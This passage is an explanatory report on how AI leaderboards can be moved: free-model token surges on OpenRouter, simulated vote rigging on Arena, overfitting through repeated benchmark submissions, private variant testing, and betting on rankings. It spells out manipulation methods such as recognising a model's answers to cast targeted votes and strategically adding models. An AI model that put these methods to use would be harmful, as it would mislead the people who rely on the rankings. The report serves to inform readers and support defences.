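A company can also raise its model's token count by making the model free. On 30 March 2026, Alibaba released a free preview of Qwen3.6 Plus on OpenRouter, on the condition that it could use prompts and answers to improve the model. OpenRouter initially reported 8.88 billion input tokens in a day. By about 1 April, the daily figure was 605 billion, with fewer than 3 billion output tokens. At Alibaba's June price, that day's use would have cost about $202,000.

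There is no sign that anyone faked this burst. Developers like to try new models, and they send far more text when a model is free. The investor Tunguz describes the same pattern across OpenRouter's data, where new models attract attention and large-scale testing, and token use surges.

Qwen3.6 Plus did not keep its lead once it had a price. Alibaba's standard version appeared on OpenRouter on 2 April, and by mid-September the model was no longer in the weekly top ten. Tenth place was then about 347 billion tokens a day, so use of the model must have fallen by at least 40% since the start of April. The price can't explain all of this drop, because more than five months had passed and Alibaba had released newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max.

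An earlier free offer had a similar effect. The news site Aigazine reported that the free version of Grok 4.1 Fast had put its maker, xAI, first among companies on OpenRouter, with 1.72 trillion tokens to Google's 1.11 trillion. In mid-September 2026, xAI had no model in the top ten. But free models don't always fade so quickly. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in ninth place that week.

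Amazon ranks free books on separate lists, but OpenRouter ranks a model's free and paid versions on the same chart, as separate entries. Tokens used on the free version don't count toward the paid version's total, and the free entry is labeled "free". But a headline about the most used model on OpenRouter may omit that label, so readers can't tell whether developers preferred the model itself or used it only because it was free.

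## How many votes would it take to move a model on a voting leaderboard?

In simulations on Arena's past votes, a few hundred extra votes were often enough to lift a model by one place, and about 3,000 moved a model from fifth to first. Visitors can't choose which models they see in a battle, so the simulated attacker had to send about 65 prompts for every useful vote, or 206,000 prompts to get from fifth to first.

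### From a battle to a rating

In a battle, Arena sends a visitor's prompt to two randomly chosen models and shows their answers without naming the models. The visitor can vote for one answer, call it a tie, or leave without voting. Arena reveals the names only after a vote.

Most people vote only a few times. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users, an average of about 3.5 each. More than a third of the votes were ties.

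Arena turns the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the formula for the first one's chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles against each other. A model 10 points ahead should win 51.4% of them, one 100 points ahead 64%, and one 400 points ahead 91%. The number 400 is a convention from chess and only sets the size of a point.

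LMArena calculates the ratings by finding the set that makes the whole record of votes most likely. Ties aside, this is the set for which every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The code, *Arena-Rank*, is public and runs all of the site's leaderboards. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the calculation gives every comparison the same weight, whenever it took place, so a model's rating is a score pooled from old and new votes alike.

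### What 100 extra votes are worth

Take a model with 1,000 wins and 1,000 losses against opponents that have the same rating as it does. If its supporters add 100 forced wins, it has won 1,100 of 2,100 battles, or 52.4%, and its rating has to rise until the formula predicts that share:

rating gain = 400 × log₁₀(1,100 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 17 points

If the model already had 10,000 wins and 10,000 losses, the same 100 votes would add less than 2 points.

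Honest votes cast after the burst dilute it just as much as votes cast before it. If the first model is in another 18,000 battles and wins half, it ends up with 10,100 wins and 10,000 losses, and its gain shrinks from 17 points to less than 2.

| Honest votes, before and after the burst together | Points gained from 100 forced wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 |
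| 20,000 | 1.7 |

The gain from supporters' votes halves each time the number of honest votes doubles. As with any pooled score, time alone doesn't change this gain, so supporters have no reason to coordinate when they vote.

Arena has not always worked like this. According to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the site at first used an online Elo score, which changes after each battle:

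new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one battle can move the rating. With a *K* of 4, chosen here for illustration, 100 forced wins in a row against opponents with the same starting rating would add about 150 points, however many battles the model had fought before. Another 125 honest votes would remove about half of that gain. An online Elo score is in effect a decaying score that decays with each new vote instead of each hour, so a burst of votes just before a snapshot would have worked very well on it.

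Arena switched to get better estimates. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that the online score never settles on a model's true rating, whereas a fit to all the votes does if a true rating exists. The switch also removed most of the benefit of a burst of votes, though that doesn't seem to have been its purpose.

New models remain the easiest to move. When a model has just reached Arena's minimum of about 1,000 votes, 100 forced wins add about 32 points to its score. Arena also tends to show newly released models more often than others, so supporters would see a new model more often, but so would honest visitors, whose votes would dilute the burst of forced wins sooner. A burst could therefore give a new model a brief peak like those on Amazon's lists, while an established model would get a tiny gain that lasts.

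### Why so many prompts produce so few votes

Someone who wants to vote for a particular model on Arena first has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues tested 22 models and, in most cases, could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer. They then simulated an attacker who votes for the target model when it seems to have written one of the answers and otherwise doesn't vote.

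They counted votes and interactions separately. An interaction is one prompt sent to the site, whether or not a vote follows. After every 1,000 interactions, they recalculated the ratings to see whether the target model had moved.

| Model and move | Votes it already had | Extra votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
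| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The number of interactions is so much higher than the number of votes almost entirely because models are picked for battles by chance, and the target model seldom appears. The simulated board had 129 models and each battle involves two of them, so a given model appears in about one battle in 65. The 696 votes that took Gemini to first place are about as many as 200 ordinary users cast, while the 45,000 interactions are closer to the activity of 13,000 users, if each prompt normally leads to a vote.

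The counts of extra votes also seem to leave out mistaken votes. An attacker who is right 95% of the time would mistake another model for the target in about 5% of the battles where the target is absent, casting more than 2,000 mistaken votes in 45,000 interactions. These would mostly favour models at random, so they probably wouldn't harm the campaign much, but they would add to the number of votes the attacker casts.

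How far a model climbs depends on its own record and the gaps above it. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, 322 extra wins raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only about 2 points, so it must have been almost level with the model in fourth place. Passing the next model took 2,367 votes in total.

Models near the bottom had collected fewer votes, and on average they needed about 30% as many extra votes as the leaders to climb a few places. LLaMA 13B rose 50 places, to 79th, with fewer than half the votes that took Claude from fifth to first, but it seems unlikely that anyone would pay for a rank that low.

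The simulated attacker also used the same method against a rival, pushing a version of ChatGPT-4o from first place to second with 557 votes and 35,000 interactions.

Huang and colleagues estimated that learning to recognise a target model would involve a one-off cost of $440 or less, and found that this would be nearly the whole cost of a campaign on a site with no defences. Arena did have defences, so the estimate doesn't cover the full cost of a campaign there. It is still far less than the $100,000 or more needed for a day in OpenRouter's top ten, because Arena's visitors don't pay for the answers they read.

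### Votes in other models' battles

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves nearly every battle unused. Min and colleagues found that votes in battles between two other models also change the target's rank.

Because all the ratings are fitted together, votes in battles between other models can change a model's rank. Suppose a rival has 1,000 wins and 1,000 losses against equal opponents and is rated 10 points above the target. About 60 forced losses would lower the rival's rating by 10 points, and the target would tie with it without taking part in any of those battles. The target's own rating can also change, because its past wins count for more if the models it beat are now rated higher.

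Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models. They chose six target models from the middle and lower parts of the board, with an average rank of 92nd, and added 20,000 new votes for each. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it by about 4 places, while voting in all battles raised it by about 10. Voting in other models' battles alone still raised the target by 5 or 6 places, so a retired model could still rise or fall.

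In another test, adding 100,000 honest votes from other people cost the attacker only about one place. The effect was smaller than in the earlier example of dilution because the new votes were spread across 129 models. Each vote compares two models, so each model received only about 1,550 votes, and the board already held around 1.5 million.

These results look more alarming than those of Huang and colleagues partly because the two groups count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, which Huang and colleagues would call an interaction. Only about 310 of the 20,000 battles would have involved the target. An attacker who voted only in those would have gained 4 places, at roughly 80 votes a place. An attacker who used every battle would have gained 10 places with up to 20,000 votes, or as many as 2,000 a place. Using every battle moves the target further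 per prompt but much less per vote, so the better method depends on whether the site limits prompts or votes.

The paper's abstract puts the number needed at only "hundreds" of new votes, but that figure is hard to find in the results. The smallest burst in the main table, 5,000 votes, produced a gain of about 5 places, or one place per 1,000 votes. A burst of 50,000 votes produced a gain of about 22 places. A few hundred votes may well lift a model by one place if the model above it has a similar score, but nothing in the table suggests they would do much more.

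The gains were also smaller for better-known models. Min and colleagues repeated the test on the 22 models Huang and colleagues used, apparently with 20,000 votes again, and the models rose about 2 places on average. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under every method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, which is consistent with the 18,000 interactions Huang and colleagues needed for the same step.

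### Choosing the prompts and the opponents

The newest study, released by Fleisig and colleagues in November 2026, covers ways to move a model without anyone having to recognise it. The researchers used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and allowed themselves up to 10,000 extra votes or up to ten extra models.

| What the attacker controls | Largest gain | How widely it worked |
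|---|---|---|
| Votes in all battles | 20 places | 23 of the 55 models rose more than 10 places |
| The prompts | 15 places | Several models reached the top five |
| Which other models are on the board | 15 places | Most gains were between 1 and 7 places |
| The prompts and the other models | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

The 45-place jump is an extreme case. Far fewer models made a large jump under the combined attack than when the attacker voted in every battle.

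Ten thousand votes are a tenth of that data set, a much larger share than Min and colleagues added. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, partly because they had been in more battles. Across all models, the best predictor of how far votes could lift a model was the number of other models within 50 points above it.

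Changing the field of opponents works because a model's Bradley–Terry score depends on its average record against all its opponents. Suppose model A wins only 45 of its 100 battles against model B. Against a third model, C, A wins 60 out of 100 and B wins 57. B ranks higher, with 112 wins to A's 105. If three copies of C are then added, and each fights the same number of battles with the same results, A has 285 wins and B has 283. A moves ahead, although B still wins most of their head-to-head battles.

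Adding copies of one model to a leaderboard can raise another model's rank, a tactic Fleisig and colleagues call "strategic nomination". One model rose from 19th place to 4th when ten copies of the model that helped it most were added. Only someone who can get models onto the board could do this, which rules out ordinary visitors but not AI companies.

Ranks can also change without an attacker. In the same data, the presence or absence of one family of models changed another model's rank by up to four places. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. A company that withdraws an old model can therefore change the ranks of many others without meaning to.

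The attack through prompts is simpler. If a model is unusually good at something, its supporters can ask only about that and vote honestly for the better answer. Fleisig and colleagues split the votes by language, found each model's best language, and added copies of the model's battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra battles had some effect.

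Some of these gains may come from luck. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and a middling model can easily win most of 20 battles by chance. They copied those results thousands of times, on the assumption that the model would keep winning. They found that the models that gained most tended to be those whose best language had few battles, which gives some reason for doubt. But models also gained up to 14 places when the researchers split the prompts by type of task, such as maths or creative work. Those groups are presumably much larger, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

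Each vote in such a campaign could be sincere, like the purchase of an author's book at a workshop, but the ranking would still mislead anyone who uses it to judge how well the model writes in English.

All of these attacks take more effort on a bigger board. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their data set, the number of extra votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion. On Arena's text board, a tenth of the votes would be more than 900,000. Applying their result to a board that large is a long extrapolation, since the largest set they tried was only twice the size of the original. Some of Arena's specialised boards, such as those for code and search, are still about as small as the data set in the study.

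A new model is a partial exception, because if its supporters vote only in its own battles, how far they can move it depends much more on its own vote count than on the board's total. A model with 1,000 votes would gain about 32 points from 100 forced wins whether the board held 100,000 votes or 9 million. Those battles would be harder to find on the bigger board if it had more models in rotation.

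### Near ties at the top

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found much smaller numbers when they asked how few changes to a set of votes would alter its ranking. In the 57,477 Arena votes, they changed which model ranked first by reversing 3 votes, deleting 5 or adding 9.

No visitor could do this, because visitors can't reverse or delete other people's votes, and the nine added votes work only if somebody chooses which models are compared. The researchers had searched for the changes that would affect the ranking most. Random changes of the same size barely changed the leaderboard's overall order.

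Nine extra votes were enough to change the leader even when the researchers chose only the pairings and let the higher-rated model win every time. In principle, a leaderboard's operator could therefore change the leader without any false votes, by choosing which models to compare more often.

The numbers are small mostly because the top two models were nearly tied. The researchers found the same thing in basketball, where reversing 15 of 109,892 historical game results was enough to change the top-rated team. But in a set of 3,355 comparisons by expert judges, they had to reverse 46 to change the leader, and adding as many as 5% more comparisons never changed it. The experts may have been more consistent than Arena's visitors, or their favourite may have had a bigger lead.

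The result also fits reasonably well with the 696 votes that took Gemini from second place to first. If the number needed grows in proportion to the data, 9 votes out of 57,477 correspond to about 260 out of 1.67 million. The remaining difference isn't surprising, since the two data sets cover different periods and Huang and colleagues' attacker couldn't choose the opponents.

Every rating has a margin of error. In a stricter test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many changes it took to put one model clearly above another, with no overlap between their margins. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes. A reader who treats models with overlapping margins as tied is therefore much harder to mislead than one who looks only at which model is first.

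They also compared their method of choosing votes with that of Min and colleagues by trying to push models into or out of the top group on seven leaderboards. Their method took about 74 votes on average, compared with about 92 for the older one. That reduction might be useful to an attacker, but it is modest after a year of research.

### How well an attacker would know the models

Nearly all of these results depend on the attacker knowing which models are in a battle, which the researchers mostly assumed. Min and colleagues' gain of 10 places comes from a simulation in which the attacker could see every model's name. When they hid the names in half of the battles, the gain fell to 4 to 6 places. In a more realistic test, on a small board with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the attacker had to work out the names from the answers. The average gain was about 5 places for an attacker with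 the full record of past votes and about 3 for one who saw only the published ratings.

Occasional mistakes in recognizing models matter less to an attacker who targets only one. Huang and colleagues found that raising LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes when the attacker always recognized the model correctly and 1,383 when the attacker was right 90% of the time. The number of interactions needed rose from 80,000 to 100,000.

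It is less clear how accurately an attacker could identify models in practice. Fleisig and colleagues tried to recognise models from their answers to ordinary visitors' prompts. They were right more than 80% of the time for most of the models whose files are public, but only about 40–50% of the time for three of OpenAI's models, when guessing would have given 25%. They used a simple method in this test and a determined attacker could probably do better, but most of the top-ranked models on these boards are ones that companies keep private.

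Image models are easier to tell apart because each tends to have a recognisable style. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 images that 19 models had made from 280 public leaderboard prompts. They named the right model about 87% of the time, against about 5% for random guessing. When they only had to decide whether an image came from one chosen model, they were right about 99% of the time. A leaderboard that supplies its own prompts is therefore not much safer than one that lets visitors write them.

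Naseh and colleagues didn't simulate any votes, so their study doesn't show how far votes would move an image model. But on a board with only those 19 models, each would appear in about one battle in ten, so an attacker would waste far fewer prompts than on a text board with 129 models.

None of these researchers tried to move a model on a live leaderboard, which would have corrupted a ranking that other people use. They ran simulations on past votes, mostly from 2024 or earlier. In the main results nobody stops the attacker, whereas Arena screens out bots and suspicious voters. The simulations can also recalculate the ranking at any time, but the real leaderboard is updated periodically, so votes packed into one hour would show up no sooner than votes spread over the days before the next update.

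## Can repeated submissions do what repeated purchases do?

Repeated submissions can raise a score by chance, without any improvement in the model. If the leaderboard keeps only the best score, the gain lasts, unlike the boost from a burst of purchases on Amazon. But submissions don't add up as purchases do, because the lower scores don't count.

### The luck in a best score

Every test score contains some luck, because the questions are only a sample of those the test's makers could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one an endless test would give. Suppose an entrant submits 27 equally good versions of a model, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and luck affects each score independently. The average of the 27 scores will be about right, but the highest will be about two standard errors too high, which gives the entrant about 10 extra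 points without a better model.

| Equally good tries | Luck in the best score, in standard errors | Points gained if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Timing doesn't affect the gain, since 27 submissions in one afternoon have the same expected best score as 27 spread over a year.

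In practice the luck is rarely independent, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in 12 families of related models on a retired Hugging Face leaderboard. It was typically about 0.7, which would cut the 10-point gain to between 5 and 6 points. In their significance tests, 27 related variants count as between 5 and 19 independent tries.

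### Climbing a public board by guesswork

An entrant who keeps only their best score throws away most of the information in the others. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how much an entrant could do with that information. They simulated a contest in which every hidden answer is yes or no, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits files of random guesses.

Each random file gets about half the answers right. The entrant discards the files that score below half, then answers each question with the majority view of the files that remain. Each of these is right very slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote of many slightly good guessers is better than any one of them. The gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of answers behind the public score. For the 4,000 public answers in their simulation, the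 arithmetic gives roughly this:

| Random files submitted | Public score of the best single file | Public score of the combined file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 64% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the combined file's gain but hardly improves the best single file. None of the gain is real, since the combined file was still right only half the time on the simulated contest's other 8,000 answers, which did not count toward the public score.

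Publishing less precise scores does little to stop this method. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the method still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points here. Rounding more coarsely than that would make it hard to tell close competitors apart.

Contestants who keep every change that raises their public score and drop every change that lowers it are unintentionally doing something similar, although no serious contestant starts from random guesses. Researchers call the result overfitting, meaning that the model fits the particular questions in the test rather than the problem.

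### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less to learn from. For each new submission, the contest's computer does the following:

1. It scores the submission on the hidden answers.
2. It compares the result with the entrant's best published score.
3. If the new result is better by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
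4. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and an entrant's published error rate is 30%. A submission with an error rate of 29.4% leaves the published rate at 30%, and the entrant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. A submission with an error rate of 28.8% lowers the published rate to 29%.

This rule still uses each entrant's best score, but small lucky gains no longer count, and entrants can no longer use them to decide which submissions to build on. With a margin of 1 point, nobody can improve more than about 100 times, which limits how much information the leaderboard reveals, however many files they submit.

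Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is very likely to stay below a constant times

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

With 4,000 answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 11%. On an ordinary board, the same increase would raise the random guesser's gain from under 4 points to about 30. But the limit is a weak guarantee for a contest of this size, because the expression comes to about 15 percentage points even before it is multiplied by the constant. They also proved that no method can push the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), which is about as large as the luck in the best of *k* tries. So although a contest can stop entrants from combining their luck, some luck will remain in the best score.

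An organiser may not know what margin to choose, so the method also has a version that sets its own. In this version, a new submission must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. When its designers tested it against a guesser who had adapted to it, the published score was inflated by no more than one would expect from picking the best of the same number of random files.

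They then reran a real Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest. But the contestants had hardly overfitted, so the Ladder had almost no overfitting to prevent.

Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that lets entrants overfit severely when the test is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an entrant with 30 accounts could force the organiser to find about 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt had foreseen the problem of multiple accounts and suggested running one Ladder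 for each place on the board instead of one for each team.

### Hidden tests and submission limits

Contest organisers have mostly relied on a simpler method, a private final test like Kaggle's. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a practical guard against overfitting.

*Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes a contestant who tested both this guard and the daily limit. The contestant used a script to resubmit slightly altered versions of the same entry five times a day, the most the platform allowed, until one got a lucky score and took first place on the public board. The contestant came seventh on the private board.

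The daily limit had done little to stop this. Five tries a day add up to 150 in a month, and luck raises the best score of 150 independent tries more than twice as much as it raises the best of five. The private test worked because the contestant couldn't see which version had scored well on it by luck.

But a hidden test becomes less reliable as the organisers report more scores from it. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged that entrants might be overfitting to them. With only 100 tasks, the score of an entrant whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, as in the example of the 27 tries.

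The best-known breach of a submission limit involved the Chinese company Baidu and ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising what photographs show. Entrants could send two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. More than 40 of the team's submissions arrived in five days in March.

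The team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). Luck alone probably doesn't explain the lead of 0.22 percentage points over Google. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so the standard error was about 0.07 points, and the lowest error rate from 200 independent tries would be about 0.18 points too low by chance. The actual effect of luck was probably well below that, because the submissions were presumably similar to one another.

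The organisers also objected that a team with that many tries can use its test results to choose what to research next, and so improve its score on the test by more than luck alone would. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect. The organisers told Baidu that its results weren't directly comparable with other teams' and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months.

Ren Wu signed the team's message to the organisers and apologised for what the team called a mistake. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team hadn't broken any rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

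### How much overfitting happens in practice

Repeated submissions seem to do little damage in ordinary contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and says entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But part of its evidence comes from contests chosen because their public and private scores differed most, so that part doesn't show how common overfitting is.

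Blum and Hardt offer a plausible explanation for the good news. Contestants who use the public board only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. A private final test gives them a reason to do this, since the prize doesn't depend on the public score.

AI benchmark boards often have no such final test, and their top scores are close together. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributed to the leading scores. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled this difference to the full number of tasks to get their estimate.

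On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for first place in February 2026 with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Their method couldn't clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 entries.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. The researchers checked the method by choosing winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it.

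This luck arises even if everyone submits only once, because the best of 173 different entrants is lucky for the same reason as the best of 173 tries by one entrant. Someone who enters many versions has more chances to get the lucky score. To halve the expected luck, a benchmark needs about four times as many tasks.

Yang and Chen looked for the effect of repeated submissions on the retired Hugging Face board, which had received 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. About two thirds of the organisations had submitted more than one model, and 3.2% had submitted at least 27. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads, each between one organisation's model and the next-ranked model from another organisation. Of these, 391 were too small to pass an ordinary significance test even if the leading organisation had tried only once. The top model's lead did pass, and on one plausible assumption about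 how similar its maker's models were, it would still be convincing if the maker had tried five versions, but not if it had tried 20.

When another AI model marks the answers, scores also vary with the choice of marker and the wording of its instructions, and adding more questions doesn't remove this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that averaging over these choices reduced the room for gaming by about 43%. Yang and Chen give the underlying figures as 56 rating points for the best of 27 variants before averaging and 32 after.

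### The private variants on Arena

Arena's score pools votes, so a company can't raise it by submitting the same model repeatedly. But before a release, a company can test several versions under anonymous labels and publish only the one with the highest pooled score.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and tried to identify who made the anonymous models in them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate board for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories.

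They also suspected that the practice was older. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead the next day. A new model is hard to develop in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without saying they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Then they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had seemed about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

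The researchers tested only two copies to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time. They simulated larger numbers, but the published figures conflict. In one place, 10 variants add about 100 points to the best score, and in another, 20 variants add about 50. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, since more variants should add more points.

Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. That is a reason to check their figures with some care, but Arena also had a stake in the dispute.

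### Do fresh votes remove the advantage?

In a public reply, Arena wrote that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that a policy it published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as Arena had room for.

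The 11 points look about right. If a third of votes are ties, a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 5 rating points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 12 points too high. This assumes that the variants' luck is independent, which it probably is. Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same company in public Arena data, presumably because each model has separate battles with different prompts. So testing the 27 variants would give the full benefit of 27 tries, which it wouldn't on a fixed test.

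Arena also objected that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true. With a standard error of about 11 points each, two identical copies typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But this doesn't refute the complaint, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

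What happens after the release can be worked out in the same way. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each of them collects 2,000 votes, and the company releases the one with the highest score. If the old votes stay in the pool, the new ones dilute their luck:

| Fresh votes after release | Points of luck left in the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 3 |
| 18,000 | 1 |

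Arena's argument therefore holds for luck, as long as the model keeps receiving votes. Dropping its old votes at release would remove the luck immediately. A model that Arena retires from battles soon after launch would keep more of the advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had largely stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

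Fresh votes can't remove an advantage that isn't luck. If a variant particularly suits the tastes of Arena's visitors, new visitors will like it too, and its score will stay high. Arena sees nothing wrong with this, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That seems fair when the company then releases that model. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), however, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its board was a version customised for human preference. Fresh votes for that version could not have measured how good the one Meta released for download was, which Arena said it would add to the board.

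Private tests also give developers more of Arena's prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed test meant to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Training on real visitors' prompts probably helps on Arena itself, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

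### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, perhaps three. Arena did neither. Its April 2026 policy explicitly allows companies to test several variants before a release, subject to the system's capacity. Arena gives the company the results privately, and the company can withdraw an anonymous model before the test is complete.

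If a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers every model tested anonymously, but Arena no longer specifies how many fresh votes it requires. In the example of the 27 variants, about half of the luck would remain after 2,000 fresh votes if the old votes still counted.

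Arena has stricter rules for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, it doesn't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A company therefore can't end the test when the score happens to be high or hide a poor result.

The policy doesn't require a company to reveal how many variants it tried, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether it belongs to the only variant the company tested or to the best of 27.

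## Who gains from a rank at one moment, and has anyone tried to fix one?

Votes on Arena's boards don't lose weight with age, so a model's supporters usually have no reason to hurry. Someone who has bet on the board does, because the bet pays according to which model is first at a stated minute. If a burst of votes wins the bet, it doesn't matter to the bettor whether honest votes later dilute the burst or Arena deletes it.

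People can place such bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 13 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 13%. Polymarket was already taking these bets on 3 January 2025, when its traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading Arena's board at the end of the month and ChatGPT a 13% chance (Mousterou, 2025).

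### The rules of the bets

Polymarket settles its "best AI model" markets using Arena's text leaderboard as it stands at noon Eastern time on a set date. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* gives the full rules for a June 2026 market, and its *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives nearly the same rules for a market on the leading company at the end of 2026. Both markets use the leaderboard without "style control", Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers.

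Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has written terms for at least three contracts on AI rankings. *TOPMODEL* covers the top model on Arena, *TOPAI* covers reaching number one there on any day, and *CODINGMODEL* covers the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark site that rewrites its questions from time to time.

| Contract | When the exchange looks | Who wins | In a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
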